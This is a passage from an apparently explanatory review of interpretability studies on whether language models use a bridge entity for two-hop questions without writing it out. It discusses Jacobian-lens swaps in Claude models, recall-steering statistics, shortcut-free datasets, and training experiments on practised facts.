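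The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier ones. The Jacobian lens is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Each of its directions corresponds to a single token, so names that span several tokens need extra work.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The Jacobian lens gives every token $v$ a direction at each layer, $d_v = A_l^\top w_v$, where $w_v$ is the token's output vector. To exchange two concepts, the researchers work out how much of each direction the hidden state contains and swap the amounts. Call the amounts $c_s$ for "spider" and $c_a$ for "ant". The new state is

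$$\hat{x}^l = x^l + (c_s - c_a)(d_a - d_s)$$

If the state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap changes it to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

Whatever "spider" and "ant" have in common, such as being small animals, cancels out in the formula, which gives it the wrong-entity control that Yang and colleagues' experiment lacked. The size of the change also comes from the model, so the representation of "ant" is only as strong as that of "spider" was. The swap is broader than recall steering in one respect, because the researchers applied it at all token positions and across a band of layers.

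On the prompt about webs, the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. They counted a trial as a success only when the answer that fit the replacement became the model's top answer. This happened in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

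In most of the failed swaps, the original concept was already weak in the lens, so there was little to exchange. The model may have represented the concept in a direction that doesn't match any single token, so a failed swap doesn't show that the model ignored the entity.

The researchers also deleted the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at every position in a band of layers, sparing those for any token that the unmodified model was about to output. In Sonnet 4.5, the widest version cut accuracy on two-hop prompts from near the maximum to near zero, while tasks such as classifying sentiment were almost unaffected. If the model had been answering mostly from memorised links that avoid these directions, more of its answers should have stayed correct. But the ten directions can include much more than the bridge entity, such as the relation in the question or a partly formed answer.

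### Did the swap bring the answer with it?

The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8". In that case, replacing "spider" with "ant" would also replace some of "8" with "6", and the model could change its answer without recalling how many legs an ant has.

The researchers tested whether swapping the bridge entities works only because the swap carries a hidden part of the answer. They compared it with swapping the answers directly, over different ranges of layers. If the hidden part were the only cause, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge-entity swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model uses the entity to find the answer.

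Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes another experiment, which replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. An answer hidden in the direction is a less natural explanation here, because the "China" direction would have to contain all four answers, and the model would still have to pick the one that fits the question.

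Not every swap worked this well. In the full test of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Country swaps worked most reliably, and number-word swaps worked poorly.

### Words and the rest of the representation

A hidden state contains more information about China than the direction for the word "China" captures. To find out which part matters for the second hop, the researchers built a fuller representation of each bridge entity without using the lens. They averaged the hidden states from prompts with different clues to the same entity and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all entities.

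They split this representation into the closest match they could build from 25 Jacobian-lens directions and the remainder. The first part, which is tied to words, accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the representation's variance. They then swapped one part at a time on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two words' own directions | 60% |
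| The part tied to words | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the original entity's word directions held fixed | 6% |

The small part tied to words was as effective as the words' own directions. The much larger remainder worked less than half as often, and most of its effect disappeared when the researchers held the word directions fixed. This suggests that later layers often turn the remainder into a form tied to words before using it.

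The 6 percent probably understates the remainder's potential effect. If the model originally represented China, holding the word directions fixed blocks any change towards France, but it also keeps a strong China signal at every layer, which the remainder has to overcome. Removing the China signal while still blocking a new France signal would separate these two effects.

### Outside tests

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. One of these commentaries, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, describes repeating several of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens built from just 25 short texts. The review concludes that models hold intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read.

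The two-hop result was less clear in Qwen. Swapping the bridge entity had a weak effect, and swapping the answer directly always worked better. The opposite happened in the middle layers of the Claude models, so the check for a hidden answer did not succeed here.

The reviewer suggests that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could work out in parallel that the answer is French and that it is a capital, then combine the two to get Paris without first settling on France. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer even though the model had not taken two steps in order. The reviewer considers this unlikely for the Claude models because of the difference in depth, but the Qwen result can't rule it out.

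*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses both lenses to read bridge entities in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It avoids one weakness of the recall score by looking up the first token of each meaningful word in a name and skipping words such as "University". It also subtracts the reading for an unrelated entity. These changes better measure whether an entity is decodable, but not whether the model uses it.

The most detailed outside interventions are in models that take images as well as text. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for the country's capital, a two-hop question in which a picture replaces the descriptive mention. Swapping the directions for the words "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer when they asked which country the flag represented, but when they asked for the capital, the model still answered Ottawa.

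They then used a wider set of 25 directions for each country, including "Canadian" and "maple" for Canada. When they replaced the part of the hidden state along all these directions with the matching part from a run with the Australian flag, the answer changed to Canberra. Across their flag questions, even five well-chosen directions per country redirected nearly every answer about capitals, but a set of about eight tokens covering spellings, translations and related forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half.

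Huang and Wang also tried 40 longer questions, which require one more fact about the capital. Replacing Canada with Greece changed "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the airport code from Copenhagen's to Singapore's instead of Kingston's. The wider set again worked better than words alone, and replacing both the country and the capital worked better still. Copying the entire hidden state succeeded every time. This is close to guaranteed if the copying includes the final layer, because the final state determines the answer.

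This is also a reason to be cautious about the wider sets. The replacement comes from a run in which the model was already answering the same question about another flag, so it may contain part of that answer. Huang and Wang excluded the answer's tokens when choosing directions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because directions for different words overlap.

Their results also show that replacing a component and removing it can have very different effects. When they swapped the flag for a plain grey image, restoring the country's component, with up to 35 directions, recovered about 85 percent of the right answers about capitals. But only 15 percent of cases passed both this test and the reverse one, in which they removed the component from a normal run to see whether the answer became wrong. The model can evidently use this component to find the capital, but it usually has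 enough other information to answer without it. Across nine models from three families, larger models depended on the component less.

### Ready to say now, or able to say later

Shi found that training a hidden state towards the output vector of a name barely helps with the second hop, while the Claude study found that directions tied to words can redirect that hop. These results seem to conflict, but both can be right.

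The main reason is that the two experiments use different directions. Shi's was $w_v$, the vector that makes the model output a word immediately. The Jacobian lens uses $A_l^\top w_v$, which also includes effects on later words. After reading "This is about Japan", a model is not about to repeat "Japan", but it is well placed to mention Japan later. The Jacobian lens can detect this readiness, which may be close to what Shi means by representing an entity in a form that later layers can use. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* supports this explanation by noting that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single output position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests, so most of the advantage came from including later words.

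The experiments also treated the rest of the hidden state differently. Shi trained the whole state towards the output vector, rescaled to the length of a normal state, so a perfect match would contain only the word. The swap changes only two directions in the state, and recall steering changes the state only along its gradient. The low accuracy in Shi's experiment may therefore come partly from what the training removed, which makes it weaker evidence that pushing towards a word is ineffective.

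Differences between models may also matter. Shi's main models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, as did the model in which swapping single words failed on the Canadian capital. Smaller models may spread an entity over more directions, so that one word captures too little of it.

Another of Shi's results fits both accounts. Shi compared 18 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, most trained on new facts by different methods, and measured how often the state at the end of the description was closer to the new entity than to the old one. Versions in which this happened at more layers answered more two-hop questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.95. Accuracy depended on whether the state resembled the model's own reading of the entity, whichever method had produced it.

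One could test the two accounts together by splitting Shi's state for "This is about Japan" into a part built from Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder, then inserting each into two-hop prompts. If the Claude result holds for the smaller models, the Jacobian-lens part, which is small and tied to words, should account for most of the improvement. If the remainder works better, these models use the entity in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

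Recall steering could also use the Jacobian lens. The gradient of the recall score would become

$$\nabla_{x^l}\mathrm{EntRec}^l = A_l^\top J^\top\Big(w_t - \sum_v p_v\,w_v\Big)$$

with $J$, the derivative of the normalisation, and the probabilities $p_v$ both calculated at $A_l x^l$. In the last few layers this would be close to the original gradient, because the two lenses nearly agree there. In the middle layers it could differ considerably, and those are the layers where the original test may have missed real use.

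### Why the percentages don't compare

The 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and the 64 percent for LLaMA-2 7B measure different events, so the small gap between them doesn't mean that the newer model uses the bridge entity only slightly more often.

| Measure | What it counts | Expected if the entity has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-effect share | Prompts where a tiny step starts to raise the consistency score | About 50% |
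| Flip rate | Prompts where the replacement's answer becomes the top answer | Close to 0% |
| Gain in probability | Average relative change in the right answer's probability | 0%, with no fixed upper limit |

Haiku 4.5's flip rate of 54 percent is a large effect, because a model that ignored the replacement would rarely give the matching answer. Chance matches are somewhat more likely for questions with few possible answers, such as the number of legs on an animal. A positive-effect share of 54 percent, by contrast, would be barely above chance.

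The positive-effect share and the flip rate don't determine each other, because the initial slope doesn't show what a larger step would do. If a small step towards "Stevie" raises the consistency score in 60 of 100 prompts but never changes the top answer, the positive-effect share is 60 percent and the flip rate for that step is zero.

The two studies also used different prompts. Many of Yang and colleagues' prompts concern obscure facts. The Claude study used 50 prompts that Sonnet 4.5 answered almost perfectly, and its researchers first confirmed that the bridge entity was visible in the lens. A fair comparison would apply both interventions to the same model and the same prompts. It would also report how often a swap changes the answer when the model knows both facts but the lens doesn't show the bridge entity.

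## What a frequency near 60 percent can show

The share of prompts with a positive effect peaks at 64, 65 and 61 percent in the 7B, 13B and 70B models. A model that never reasoned through the bridge entity would already score about 50 percent, so these figures don't mean that the models do so on about 60 percent of prompts. A more cautious reading is that their latent reasoning is partial, though "partial" can mean several things.

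### Partial and systematic reasoning

The opposite of partial reasoning is systematic reasoning. The term comes from a 1988 paper in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of the mind. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) quotes their claim that the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. For example, someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

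For two-hop prompts, latent reasoning is systematic if the model uses the bridge entity to reach its answer whenever it has learned both facts. A model that gets from "Superstition" to Lula through Stevie Wonder should also get from *Ubik* to Chicago through Philip K. Dick, provided it has learned who wrote the novel and where he was born. Latent reasoning is partial if the model makes some use of bridge entities but does not meet this standard.

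The standard concerns the process inside the model. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that by systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn also meant a property of mental representations. A model that had memorised every two-hop answer would behave systematically without combining any facts. Perfect systematicity is probably too strict a test, though. As *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) recounts, some critics replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed.

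A model can fall short in three ways:

- **It uses the bridge entity on some prompts only.** It might go through the singer for "Superstition" but follow a memorised link for "Thriller".
- **It uses the bridge entity weakly on every prompt.** Stevie Wonder always adds a little to Lula's probability, but other influences usually decide the answer.
- **It carries out only one of the two steps.** It identifies the singer but doesn't look up his mother, or it could look her up but doesn't identify the singer.

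The difference matters to an engineer who edits the model's stored name for a singer's mother. If the model uses the stored name on only some prompts, the new name appears in its answers about some of the singer's songs. If it uses the stored name weakly on every prompt, the new name becomes slightly more probable for every song but is rarely the most probable answer. If it identifies the singer but doesn't go on to look up the mother, the edit changes none of these answers.

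Researchers have reported that models sometimes use the bridge entity too weakly and sometimes don't use it at all. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) studied attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism) that carry an already identified bridge entity into the answer. Strengthening these heads corrected failed two-hop answers in several languages without changing the model's weights. The paper attributes such failures to a circuit with too little influence, not to missing knowledge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by contrast, reports that higher layers often don't use the entity at all.

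### From the share to a claim about reasoning

The argument from a share above 60 percent to partial reasoning needs six premises:

1. Recall steering gives the model more of the bridge entity.
2. The consistency score rises because the model draws on what it knows about that entity.
3. If the model made no use of the entity, the score would rise on half of the prompts.
4. The observed share is reliably above half.
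5. A model that responds to extra recall also uses the recall it produces by itself.
6. Where the score doesn't rise, the model isn't using the entity.

The first five would show that the model uses bridge entities at least sometimes. Only the sixth turns "at least sometimes" into "not always".

Recall steering strengthens the token "Stevie" in the model, and the comma test showed that this can help the model name the singer later. But Shi's experiments suggest that pushing the model towards the token only weakly supplies the entity, so the first premise holds in a weak form.

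The premise about stored knowledge is less secure, because sharpening or a general signal that the sentence is about a musician can also raise the consistency score. The share stays at 59 to 62 percent when Yang and colleagues score the true answer's probability instead, but either could raise that probability too.

The 50 percent baseline has the weakest support. It holds for a model with random weights, but nobody has measured how often steering a trained model towards the wrong singer would help. The observed share is well above half, so the fourth premise holds for this dataset.

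The fifth premise wrongly equates how sensitive an answer is to a signal with how much the signal contributes to it. Suppose Lula's logit rises by 0.3 for each unit of "Stevie" in the hidden state. If the state contains no "Stevie", the slope is still positive, although "Stevie" contributes nothing in the ordinary run. Now suppose the logit stops rising after one unit and the state already contains three. The slope is zero, yet removing "Stevie" would lower the logit by 0.3. The gradient test would therefore count the first model as a success and could miss the second.

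The sixth premise can fail because the model already recalls "Stevie" fully, because the two output distributions already match perfectly, or because later layers respond poorly to the steering direction. It is less likely to fail because the model doesn't know the second fact, who the singer's mother is. The share came no closer to 100 percent on the 9,734 prompts where all three models gave the right one-hop answer, peaking at only 62, 65 and 62 percent.

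### Some prompts strongly or every prompt weakly

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of prompts always responds positively to steering, while the others are coin flips. The positive-effect share $s$ is then

$$s = q + \tfrac12(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 2s - 1$$

A share of 0.64 gives $q = 0.28$, and a share of 0.61 gives $q = 0.22$. On this account, the 7B model uses the bridge entity on 28 of every 100 prompts. Half of the other 72 prompts have positive slopes by chance, which brings the total to 64.

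The coin flips stand for side effects that are as likely to help as to hurt. If steering tends to hurt on some of the other prompts, $q$ must be larger. In the extreme case, 64 percent of prompts always respond positively and 36 percent always respond negatively.

A weak tendency on every prompt can produce the same share. Let the bridge entity add the same small amount $\mu$ to the slope of every prompt, and let unrelated side effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the side effects follow a normal distribution, then

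$$s = \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 0.64 requires $\mu$ to be 0.36 times $\sigma$, and a share of 0.61 requires 0.28 times. The model now uses the bridge entity on every prompt, but on 36 percent of them the side effects outweigh it. The same 64 percent therefore fits use on 28 percent of prompts and use on all of them.

The results for individual fact composition types show that the tendency is not equally strong for all of them. The type about founders of universities has 1,122 prompts and a peak of 86 percent in the 7B model. If the true share were 64 percent for every type, the standard error for this one would be 1.4 points, and its peak would be about 15 standard errors too high. The tendency could still be weak and fairly uniform within each type.

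Psychologists face a similar problem in telling whether an effect is strong in some people or weak in everyone. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* uses simulated brain-recording experiments to show that the average effect and the share of people who show it can differ. Psychologists can address this by testing each person many times. The gradient test gives only one sign per prompt at each layer, so it can't establish whether the effect is reliable for any single prompt.

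Testing five wordings of every prompt would help show whether some prompts always respond positively. If 28 percent always do and the rest have a 50 percent chance with each wording, about 30 percent of prompts will be positive all five times. If every prompt has an independent 64 percent chance each time, only 11 percent will be. TwoHopFact doesn't allow this test because it has a single template for each relation. The test would also fail if the side effects came from the song or the singer, since these stay the same in every wording.

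A second option is to keep the size of each effect. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* notes that reducing an effect to yes or no can lose information, and recommends estimating the share of people whose effect exceeds each of many thresholds. Raw slopes aren't comparable between prompts, but dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{c \cdot r}{\|c\|\,\|r\|}$$

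About 95 percent of cosines between random directions in the 7B model's 4,096 dimensions lie within 0.03 of zero. Strong use on 28 percent of prompts should produce a separate group of much larger cosines, while weak use on all prompts should shift the whole distribution slightly. Gradients in a trained model aren't random directions, so steering towards the wrong singer would give a better baseline than this calculation.

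### Whether the two steps go together

If recall and use belong to one pathway, they should tend to succeed on the same prompts. If they are unrelated, the share of prompts where both succeed should equal the product of their separate shares. The table compares that product, calculated from the peak shares, with the highest joint share Yang and colleagues observed. The last column gives the layers where the first-hop, second-hop and joint shares peak.

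| Model and substitution | Product of the peaks | Observed joint peak | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, entity | 0.71 × 0.64 = 0.45 | 0.46 | 31, 30, 30 |
| 7B, relation | 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40 | 0.38 | 20, 30, 30 |
| 13B, entity | 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.47 | 0.43 | 39, 14, 35 |
| 13B, relation | 0.64 × 0.65 = 0.42 | 0.37 | 36, 14, 35 |
| 70B, entity | 0.78 × 0.61 = 0.48 | 0.45 | 79, 40, 73 |
| 70B, relation | 0.76 × 0.61 = 0.46 | 0.43 | 75, 40, 74 |

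If the two hops were independent, their joint share at any layer could not exceed the product of their peak shares. A joint share clearly above that product would show that the hops tend to occur together. Only the 7B model with entity substitution exceeds it, and rounding could account for the difference. A joint share below the product is harder to interpret, because the peaks fall in different layers. In the 13B model, for example, the second-hop share peaks at 65 percent, 21 layers before the joint share peaks, and must be lower at the later layer.

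The 7B model allows a closer check, since its second-hop and joint peaks are both at layer 30. Suppose a single pathway runs on the 28 percent of prompts from the mixture example. Both hops succeed there, and on the remaining prompts steering is a coin flip. If $f$ is the first-hop share, the joint share should be

$$q + \tfrac12(f - q) = \tfrac12(f + q)$$

With the peak values of $f$, this gives about 50 percent for entity substitution and 46 percent for relation substitution. The observed figures, 46 and 38 percent, are closer to what independence predicts.

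However, the first-hop share at layer 30 may be below its peak. For the pathway to fit, that share would have to be 64 percent with entity substitution and 48 percent with relation substitution. For independence to fit, it would have to be 72 and 59 percent, respectively. Because 48 percent is below chance, the relation results in particular count against this strict version of the pathway.

A looser version could still be true. If the description already produces strong recall of "Stevie", extra recall may do little, and steering will work best on prompts where recall is too weak. This would weaken or even reverse the association between the hops. Comparing the slope with the actual recall score on each prompt would reveal this pattern, whereas the joint count uses only whether recall was higher than on one altered prompt.

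The order of the layers also fits a single pathway poorly. If there were one, recall should rise first, and steering should then affect the answer until later layers have used the entity. With entity substitution, recall instead peaks at the last layer of all three models, where no later position can use it. That late peak may have more to do with the logit lens, which measures how ready the model is to output a name, than with when the model identifies the singer.

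The joint results also don't establish that models often carry out only one step. Yang and colleagues use "partial multi-hop reasoning" to mean success on at least one hop. Its rate exceeds 80 percent in the 7B model's later layers, but that includes prompts where both hops succeed. If the first-hop share at layer 30 is close to 71 percent, exactly one hop succeeds on about 43 percent of prompts, compared with the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses.

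### How precise the shares are

The standard error of a share $s$ measured on $n$ independent prompts is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times this, or less than half a percentage point for all 45,595 prompts. Even a share of 50.5 percent would be statistically significant, although in the mixture example it would mean that the model used the bridge entity on only 1 percent of prompts. Statistical significance is therefore weak evidence of how much latent reasoning takes place.

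Prompts of the same type may respond alike, which would make the true margin wider. The types also differ greatly in size, so an average over TwoHopFact is about as precise as an average over 21 equally large types. If the true shares vary across types with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin for generalising to other kinds of question would be about 6 points. A share of 61 percent would still exceed 50 percent by more than that margin, but the gap between 61 and 64 percent would not support a general claim about model size.

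Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a large dataset doesn't justify the usual margins of error for its small parts. The type about presidents and national anthems has only 38 prompts. Its peak in the 7B model is 84 percent, and the usual margin is about 12 points, which gives a range of 73 to 96 percent.

Even that range is somewhat too optimistic. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples. For 32 successes in 38 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 70 to 93 percent.

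Neither range accounts for the choice of the best layer. If the true share for this type were 73 percent at each of ten layers, with independent sampling errors, the highest of the ten measured shares would average about 84 percent. Sampling errors at neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation depends on how closely the layers' results agree. A researcher could avoid it by using half of the prompts to choose the layer and the other half to measure the share, but for this type that would leave only 19 prompts for the measurement.

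The type also has high peaks in the 13B and 70B models, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one model. But all three models were tested on the same 38 prompts, so other anthem questions might not give the same result.

### Is the share a lower bound?

Yang and colleagues suggest that the effects they found may be only a lower bound on how well the models can combine facts internally. They tested one pathway and changed one layer at a time, at a single position, using only the first token of the entity's name. Each of these restrictions could make the test miss cases where a model does combine facts.

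The restriction to one layer has the clearest effect. Suppose a model uses the bridge entity on every prompt, at layer 12 for half of them and at layer 20 for the other half. At either layer, the result is positive for the half of the prompts that use the entity there and, by chance, for half of the rest, so the share is 75 percent rather than 100. Larger models have more layers across which this use could be spread, which could hide an improvement with size. Counting a prompt as positive if any layer is positive would not solve the problem, because with dozens of layers nearly every prompt would count as positive by chance.

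The single position matters because the model may also hold information about the singer elsewhere. That could explain some of the answers that stayed correct when Shi blocked attention to the end of the description. The first token causes further losses when it is a word such as "University", which identifies almost nothing.

Other experiments suggest that a model can do more with extra processing than it does when it reads a prompt once. Biran and colleagues corrected many failures by giving a later hidden state a second pass through earlier layers, though Serval's control raises doubts about how much of that gain came from the bridge entity. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, accuracy on two-hop questions rose when the prompt repeated the problem or included filler tokens.

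Instead of recalling the bridge entity, a model could use a single combined relation, such as "mother of the singer of". Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether models break a question into steps or encode the combined relation directly. For arbitrary facts such as mothers' names, however, a combined relation has to store an answer for each song, so missing this route would not make the test underestimate how much the model combines facts.

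The lower-bound argument works only if the errors go in one direction. Let $u$ be the fraction of prompts on which the model uses the bridge entity, $a$ the chance that such a prompt tests positive, and $b$ the chance that any other prompt does. Then

$$s = a\,u + b\,(1-u), \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

The table gives $u$ for the 7B model's share of 64 percent.

| Chance of a positive test when the model uses the entity | $b$ = 50% | $b$ = 55% | $b$ = 60% |
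|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 47% | 36% | 20% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

Reading down the table shows why the share might be a lower bound on use. The more often the test misses real use, the more use the same share implies, and if the test detects only 64 percent of cases, the model could be using the entity on every prompt. Reading across shows that the share could also overstate use, because sharpening, general information about musicians and copied names could all push $b$ above 50 percent. If $b$ were 64 percent, the result would be compatible with no use at all.

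The errors could also push $b$ below 50 percent. Steering might make the model more likely to write "Stevie" and less likely to write "Lula", which would strengthen the case for a lower bound. Copying is probably less of a concern for the 13B and 70B peaks, at layers 14 and 40, than for the 7B peak near the output. But general information about musicians could inflate the share at any depth.

Steering towards the wrong entity would help to estimate both unknowns. Suppose that on prompts where the model uses the bridge entity, steering towards the right name always has a positive effect and steering towards the wrong name always has a negative one, while on other prompts either name has a positive effect with the same chance $b$. Then $u$ is the share of prompts where the right name has a positive effect minus the share where the wrong name does. If steering towards "Stevie" had a positive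 effect on 64 percent of prompts and steering towards "Michael" on 50 percent, the model would be using the bridge entity on 14 percent of prompts, and $b$ would be 58 percent. If the share for "Michael" were only 36 percent, $u$ would be 28 percent again and $b$ would be 50 percent.

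## Why some questions use the bridge entity and others do not

Recall steering raises the consistency score on more than 80 percent of prompts for a few fact composition types, but on little more than half for others. The measurement causes some of this spread, since steering towards a word like "United" or "The" hardly identifies an entity. The rest may come from how the model answers each type of question. It may have learned a direct link from "Superstition" to Lula, the mother of the song's singer, Stevie Wonder. It may have stored who his mother is but never been trained to retrieve her name without his name in the text. Or it may retrieve Lula at the same time as Stevie Wonder rather than after him.

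### Direct links

A direct link, or shortcut, between the first entity and the answer forms most easily when the two appear together in the training text. For example, a prompt about the Summer Olympics held in Scarlett Johansson's birth year might end with "the country of". A model could give the correct answer, the United States, without using the year 1984, either because her name often appears near the answer or because the answer is a common way to finish "the country of".

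How often a model can answer from a direct link between the first entity and the answer depends on the type of question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities against Dolma, a public training corpus. For 85 percent of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. The figure was 100 percent for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21 percent for questions about the country's name in Urdu. If TwoHopFact varies as much, a model could answer some of its 52 types largely from direct links but have few such links for others.

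### A test without shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues then built SOCRATES, a dataset meant to exclude shortcuts. They started from well-known facts that people rarely combine in writing, which gave about 100,000 candidate questions. They dropped questions with an easier route to the answer, such as one asking which country hosted an event in a person's birth year when the person was also born in that country. Because some names reveal a country, as "University of Washington" does, they also asked two language models to guess the country from the name of the person or university alone, and dropped the question if either succeeded.

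The main filter was a search through about 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora. It removed every question for which any name for the first entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. About 32,000 questions remained. The researchers then reduced the large number of questions about years, which left 7,232 questions of 17 types.

The questions were then filtered further for each of the 41 models tested. A question counted only if the model answered both one-hop questions correctly. It didn't count if the model could still give the answer with the first entity deleted ("In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of"), or if the model wrote out the bridge entity before answering. The table shows how often the two best models answered the remaining questions correctly.

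| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All kinds, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The bridge entity is a year in 96 percent of the dataset, so the low overall scores mostly reflect questions of that kind. The models could combine these facts when they were allowed to write out their reasoning. GPT-4o's overall score, for example, rose from 7.6 to 92.8 percent.

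Leftover shortcuts probably don't explain the success with countries. The researchers also used Google Search to remove questions whose first entity and answer appeared together on any web page it found. In the five models with enough questions left, the score for countries fell by an average of only 3 percent of its value. Shortcuts do matter elsewhere, as the models' average score was about three times as high on a comparison dataset without safeguards against them.

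The difference between countries and years therefore needs another explanation, which seems to lie partly in the first hop. The researchers recovered the bridge entity from Mistral 7B with Patchscopes more often when it was a country than a year, although the model had learned both facts in every case. They speculate that facts about countries appear together more often in training data, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

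SOCRATES doesn't fully support the ranking from the gradient test. "Founder of person's undergraduate university" is one of only two question types with a share above 80 percent on that test in all three LLaMA-2 models. SOCRATES contains 33 questions of this type, which make up most of its questions with a university as the bridge entity. Across all the university questions, models that knew more of the facts were hardly better at combining them, whereas for countries they were much better. The university group is too small for a firm conclusion, but models can respond well to steering on a type of question without answering it well.

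### Shortcut and latent cases in LLaMA-2

SOCRATES tests newer models, mostly by looking at their outputs. *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of two of the models from the steering experiment. It classifies a prompt as a shortcut case if the model can still give the answer when the first entity or one of the relations is masked. A prompt is a latent case if the model can't answer it with any of those parts masked, it has a single answer, and the model uses the bridge entity when it writes out its reasoning.

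| Model | Two-hop prompts | Shortcut cases | Latent cases | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4,728 | 1,878 | 328 | 2,522 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5,530 | 2,246 | 543 | 2,741 |

Shortcut cases outnumber latent cases by nearly six to one in the 7B model and four to one in the 13B model. The masking test may overstate these ratios. If a prompt asks for the language of Machu Picchu without mentioning a country, a model might still recall Peru and use it to reach Spanish, and the test would classify that as a shortcut.

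The hidden states suggest that models seldom use the bridge entity in shortcut cases. Yang, Sun and colleagues applied the logit lens at the end of the first entity's name, took the 1,000 most probable tokens, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity. In the 7B model, the share was 58 percent for latent cases and 5 percent for shortcut cases. For passages about the answer, the shares were similar, at 38 and 35 percent. If the model used the bridge entity in most shortcut cases, the 5 percent figure should have been higher.

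They also made tokens related to the bridge entity less likely at that position and converted the result back into a hidden state. This lowered the probability of the right answer, though less in the 13B model than in the 7B model. They report the result only for latent cases. Without the same test on shortcut cases, we can't tell whether some of the drop is general damage from changing so many tokens at once.

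Another of their experiments suggests that a model can switch from one route to the other. They trained the models further on text that mentioned the first entity and the answer together. In the latent cases, the 7B model's count for the bridge entity fell from 58 to 27 percent, while its count for the answer barely changed. So a direct link can displace the bridge entity, and how often two names appear together may help determine which route a type of question takes.

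The shortcut explanation predicts that recall steering should help more often in the latent cases than in the shortcut cases, and that types with a low share should contain more shortcuts. A shortcut wouldn't always bring the share down to 50 percent, though, because a model with a direct link to Lula may still respond to extra information about Stevie Wonder.

### Practice with the second fact

Shortcuts can explain why a model doesn't need the bridge entity, but not why a model that knows both facts and has no shortcut still gets the answer wrong, as GPT-4o did on most questions about years. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces such failures to what the model practised in training.

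The researchers trained an 8-layer model from scratch on invented facts, so they knew everything it had seen. There were 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. The model saw every fact on its own, and it also saw 273,600 two-hop questions built from 38,000 of those facts. It never had to combine the other 2,000 facts with anything during training.

This gives four groups of new two-hop questions, depending on whether the model had practised combining each fact. The paper labels them II, OI, IO and OO, where I means a practised fact and O an unpractised one. The last column gives the accuracy of a modified model described below.

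| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

Whether the standard model fails depends only on the second fact. If the model has often had to recall who Stevie Wonder's mother is to answer questions about "Sir Duke" and other songs of his, it can answer the same question about "Superstition". If it has only read about his mother in sentences that name him, it can't, even though it knows who sang the song.

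A patching test showed that the first hop was working. The logit lens indicated that the bridge entity had formed by layer 5. The researchers replaced the hidden state there with one from a different fact about the same entity, much like swapping "the singer of 'Superstition'" for "the singer of 'Sir Duke'". If the model still gives the right answer, the two states are interchangeable.

Early in training, the states were usually not interchangeable. States from practised facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer questions made from two practised facts. States from unpractised facts became interchangeable later, at about the time the model began to answer questions whose first fact was unpractised. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model did depend on the state's contents.

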